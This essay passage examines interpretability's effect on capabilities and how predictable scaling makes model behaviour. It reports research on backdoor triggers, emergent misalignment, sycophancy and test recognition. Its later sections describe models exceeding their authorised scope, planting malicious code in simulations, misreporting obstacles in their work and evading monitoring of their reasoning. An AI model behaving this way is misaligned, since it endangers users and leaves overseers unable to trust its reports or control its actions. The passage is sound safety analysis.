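
The best-known contribution to capabilities began with induction heads. If a text reads "Dr Zorin arrived late. Nobody had warned Dr", an induction head helps the model continue with "Zorin", even if the name appears nowhere in its training data. One component marks each token with the token before it, so "Zorin" carries the mark "Dr". In a later layer, the induction head finds the token whose mark matches the current token and copies that token, "Zorin". This explains why components that attend to the previous token formed before induction heads in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model.

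Anyone who wants to replace the Transformer with a cheaper design can turn this mechanism into a test. For example, a small network might be given "k 4 p 7 c 2 p" and have to output 7. If a new design can't learn this, it will probably do poorly at using names and facts from earlier in a document. The designer can find this out for a few dollars, before paying for a large training run.

The two designs linked to research on induction heads, H3 (2022) and Hyena (2023), have not displaced the Transformer. They still show how understanding a mechanism can reduce trial and error, but that doesn't mean the research brought dangerous capabilities much nearer. People who worried about Hyena in 2023 were worried about what it might lead to.

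### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that whatever people hoped to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He thought that using it to audit a model for deception was out of reach. Like Nate Soares, he also feared that successful interpretability would help capabilities and that any really useful result would be too dangerous to publish.

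He later reviewed each of his claims, when Claude 3.5 was considered a frontier model. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he no longer considered audits for deception out of reach. But he still couldn't name an interpretability method that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model, and the first major audits for deception had not used interpretability. He also saw little progress in finding circuits. To show what features can't rule out, he gave the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder on texts without the trigger, they won't find a feature for deception.

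He retracted most of what he had said about the danger of interpretability advancing capabilities. He said it hadn't significantly improved them, and that removing an ability from a model with these methods seemed easier than adding one. But he mentioned work by Sieve, which claimed to steer a model more precisely than prompts could in a commercial task with very long inputs. He also wouldn't be surprised if interpretability one day led to a new kind of AI that needs much less data, which is the same rare but large gain that people fear from theory in general.

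The blackmail experiment is a partial answer to his challenge. Without access to a model's internals, researchers can rewrite a test to look more like real use. Gurnee and colleagues checked eleven sets of tests rewritten this way. The score for recognising a test fell in all eleven, clearly in eight, but earlier research had found that rewriting doesn't remove the recognition altogether. Suppressing the representations goes further, although it can disturb the model in other ways.

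In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. This means starting from a particular safety problem and using whatever method helps, whereas ambitious interpretability aims for a thorough account of how a network works. Nanda's comments on the lens help explain the change. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important and wouldn't be surprised if it failed in any given investigation, but he thinks almost no existing method is that reliable. Several unreliable methods can still check one another. He also expects that monitoring a model's written reasoning won't work forever, because larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

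Richard Ngo objected that engineering was replacing science. In 2023 he had defended interpretability against Charbel-Raphaël by arguing that nobody can foresee the uses of a breakthrough, just as nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood it. He wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise before they had to rely on it. He thought the pragmatic programme was nominally engineering but might turn into something less, since a project to stop models from behaving differently under test could end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

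Another safety researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from engineering in this broad sense, which includes a lot of academic science. The researcher added that such work could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Ngo accepted that it might reduce the risk, but only if people got lucky in an important way, and he thought it could easily do harm too.

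The lens belongs partly to each side of this dispute. Gurnee and colleagues used it to test a scientific idea about working memory, and it turned out to be practical enough for Nanda to want to try it on Google's models. The two programmes may still affect capabilities differently. A method for investigating one suspicious transcript teaches people little about how to build the next model, whereas a full account of how a network reasons would teach them far more. Chris Olah's hope of designing AI systems deliberately also depends on having such an account.

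### Which effects researchers have measured

Researchers have measured interpretability's contribution to safety much better than its contribution to capabilities. For safety, they have compared models with and without planted goals, counted blackmail attempts, and reversed the effect of training by suppressing particular patterns. The evidence for capabilities consists mostly of citations, a company's claim about one product, and opinions about what might happen. Nobody in these debates offers a figure for how much compute interpretability has saved, though such figures exist for Muon and Chinchilla.

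Publication bias could distort the evidence on both sides. Anthropic developed the lens, chose the audits to demonstrate it on and sells the models it audited. Gurnee and colleagues describe six cases from their audits and found revealing words in all of them. Six successes would be impressive if they had examined ten cases, but much less so if they had examined two hundred. Nanda asked for more data on the lens's reliability and false positive rate, which would also help readers judge how typical the six cases are.

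On the capabilities side, a new architecture credited to interpretability research gets attention, while similar ideas that fail usually go unpublished, which makes the spillover look larger than it is. Secrecy makes it look smaller, because a researcher who follows Soares's advice will keep a dangerous insight private, and so will a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Anthropic could correct much of the bias on the safety side by reporting every audit in which its staff used the lens, including those where they found nothing with it. But a company that had learned to train its models more cheaply by studying their internals would have little reason to tell anyone.

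## What scaling makes predictable and what it does not

A company that plans to train a larger model can forecast its average error before paying for the run. This counts in favour of scaling, because people can prepare for what they can predict. It also partly answers the claim that prediction requires understanding, since developers successfully extrapolate the curves relating error to scale even though nobody knows why the curves have the shape they do. But average error is only loosely related to the things people fear.

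### A forecast made before training

In 2023, OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration that a large model's final loss can be predicted from smaller models. Tuning GPT-4 at full size was impractical, so OpenAI's researchers built training methods that behave the same way at every scale. They used these methods to train a series of smaller models and fitted the final losses with a power law plus a constant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they made their forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from it. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but the forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that wasn't in the training data.

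Other developers see similar curves. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reviews published measurements and reports that nearly all studies that fit a power law without a constant term find that loss falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The improvement is slow but predictable enough for a company to decide whether a training run is worth its price.

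This predictability is partly due to research that seeks to understand machine learning, since methods such as μP help keep small and large runs comparable. The small runs also have to be sound, as Kaplan's misleading curves showed.

### From average error to particular skills

A developer who knows a model's loss still doesn't know whether it can write a working program. OpenAI therefore also tried to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. For a group of problems, its researchers found that approximately

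−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, so that −log(0.10) = 2.3, and suppose k is 0.2. With a thousand times the compute, this falls to 2.3 ÷ 1,000^0.2 = 0.58, which is a pass rate of 56%.

The researchers recorded their predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how smaller models had done. Their forecast for the third-easiest group, based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

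This method works only if the smaller models sometimes succeed, because a pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm and leaves no trend to extend. OpenAI limited it to problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts. The method is therefore least useful for abilities that no model has yet shown, which are the ones regulators would most like to be warned about.

A trend can also reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds at the time and regardless of the outcome. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

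In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI found that scores on individual tasks are harder to forecast than a combined score across tasks. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of difficult language tasks and 18 points for individual tasks.

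Results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, follow a similar pattern. In his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether the model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks was on the existing trend or slightly above it. But he saw a "huge jump" on one test, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model.

The testers also disagreed about what the finished model could do, and such disagreement makes abilities hard to forecast. OpenAI's tests suggested very little progress in dangerous biology, while Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. The security firm Irregular found no improvement in cyberattack skills over GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI called the new model one of its two most capable for such tasks.

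### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. In many of the paper's examples, such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply in larger models.

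In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the sharpness usually comes from the scoring. Arithmetic tests often give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When the team gave partial credit, the scores of GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. On one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both harsh. The team also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

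For example, suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, its errors are independent, and each tenfold increase in compute halves its error rate per step. If its accuracy on each step is p, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Compute | Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
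| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 78% |

A team that ran 100 whole tasks on each model would probably see no successes from the smallest, one from the next and about 12 from the third, and might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly. A team that measured single steps would see steady progress. The logarithm of the whole-task success rate also shows steady progress, since log(p^20) = 20 log p, and this is one reason why OpenAI worked with the logarithm of the pass rate. But the smallest model succeeds only about once in 27,000 attempts, so a team that could test only whole tasks would need a great many attempts to measure its success rate.

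Schaeffer's team is right that such a jump can come from smooth progress, but the jump can still be harmful. An attacker who needs 20 steps to break into a hospital's computers gains little from completing only some of them, so the hospital's risk depends on the chance that all 20 succeed, shown in the last column of the table. That chance rises from almost nothing to more than a third as accuracy per step goes from 60% to 95%.

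Forecasting that rise requires knowing the steps in the task, the model's accuracy on each, and whether it can recover from mistakes. If a model with 90% accuracy corrected half of its errors, its effective accuracy would be 95% and its success rate would triple. Developers can measure some of this by experiment, without a theory of how the network works, but they have to think of the dangerous task first.

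### What average loss leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of loss would tell us little about rare behaviour. Suppose that one token in ten million comes at a point where a model could issue a destructive command, and that a change in training raises the probability that it does so from zero to one in a thousand. The loss at those points rises by −log(0.999), or about 0.001, so the average loss rises by about 0.0000000001, which is too little to notice on a chart. But if the model writes a trillion tokens a day, it will issue about a hundred destructive commands daily.

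Training can also change a model's behaviour in situations unlike any in the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no discussion of ethics, politics or AI.

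The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included dangerous advice and proposals that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

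Several controls helped narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough. Models fine-tuned on insecure code didn't become misaligned either when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The model trained on the original examples seems to have learned something from their deceit, beyond the flawed code itself. It also differed from a model trained to accept harmful requests, because it still usually refused them.

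The team then trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models gave misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have judged such a model safe.

Betley's result concerns fine-tuning rather than scale, but it shows a limit on what a developer can learn from a loss curve. The model learned to produce the kind of code it was trained on, so its loss on that code would have suggested that training had succeeded. The team also surveyed researchers who hadn't seen the results, and the respondents found them very surprising.

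Interpretability research later offered an explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and co-authors at OpenAI, reported that such models had features corresponding to misaligned characters. One "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly, and researchers could use it to predict whether a model would become misaligned. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. This understanding gave researchers a way to detect the problem, but only after they had found it by testing, and the repair was more fine-tuning.

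### Whether safety improves with scale

If larger models became safer automatically, developers would have less need to predict each fault. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether more capable models do better on safety tests. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a measure of each model's general capability.

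They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with scores arranged so that higher meant safer, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means they are reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe. They made the same comparison with training compute for the 21 models that had an estimate.

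| Safety test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% | −31.6% |
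| Not repeating the user's opinion back (sycophancy) | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks was 67.5%. The first three tests therefore mostly measure what those benchmarks already measure. A company could train a larger model, report a better score on TruthfulQA and present this as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Chinchilla's greater general ability probably explains much of its large lead over Gopher on TruthfulQA.

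They suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measurement. They describe the last two correlations as low, which is misleading for sycophancy. Its correlation of −66.8% is strongly negative, meaning that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

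Even within one topic, such as calibration, the choice of measure can determine the result. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the score measures accuracy as well as calibration. On a large set of exam questions, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure of calibration alone.

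Patients are better off with a chatbot that repeats fewer medical myths, even if the improvement comes from greater capability. But that improvement arrives whenever anyone scales up, so a concerned researcher has little reason to work on scaling to bring it about. The study also compares models from companies that used different training data and put different amounts of effort into safety, so its results don't isolate the effect of scale. Its models were chatbots from 2024 or earlier, whereas many of the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents that act for hours with little supervision.

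Tests of newer agents are also hard to summarise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

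The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the institute placed the models in simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often they planted malicious code, without authorisation, in software used by others. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation.

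So the order of the two models reversed depending on the situation. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### The release that OpenAI called off

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October, because of internal test results. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns*, 2026).

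The model was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them early. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it could carry on without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this might be unsafe. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain says that developers have to find the right balance between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult.

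OpenAI caught this fault in testing, before customers had the model. Finding it didn't require a theory of deep learning, because the model overstepped often enough in the tests for someone to notice. The case therefore supports the view that trial and error can deal with many safety problems, including some serious ones.

This case doesn't show that theory would have prevented the fault. When OpenAI cancelled the release, it still had to investigate what had caused the decline. Perhaps training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles also teaches it to treat a user's limits as obstacles. OpenAI could test this idea by training several versions with different rewards and counting how often each one exceeds those limits, but that would be more trial and error. Theorists would have a much stronger case if they could predict how often a model would do this from the data and the rewards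 before training began.

The case also doesn't show that scale was the cause, since a new version can differ from the old one in its data and rewards as well as its compute. A cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October, changed in the opposite direction. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), it is more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations.

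GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This omission resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1's release.

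The card also reports more signs that the model recognises tests and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores can't establish that. But OpenAI caught GPT-6.1's faults because the model showed them during testing, and a model that recognises more tests may not show its faults there.
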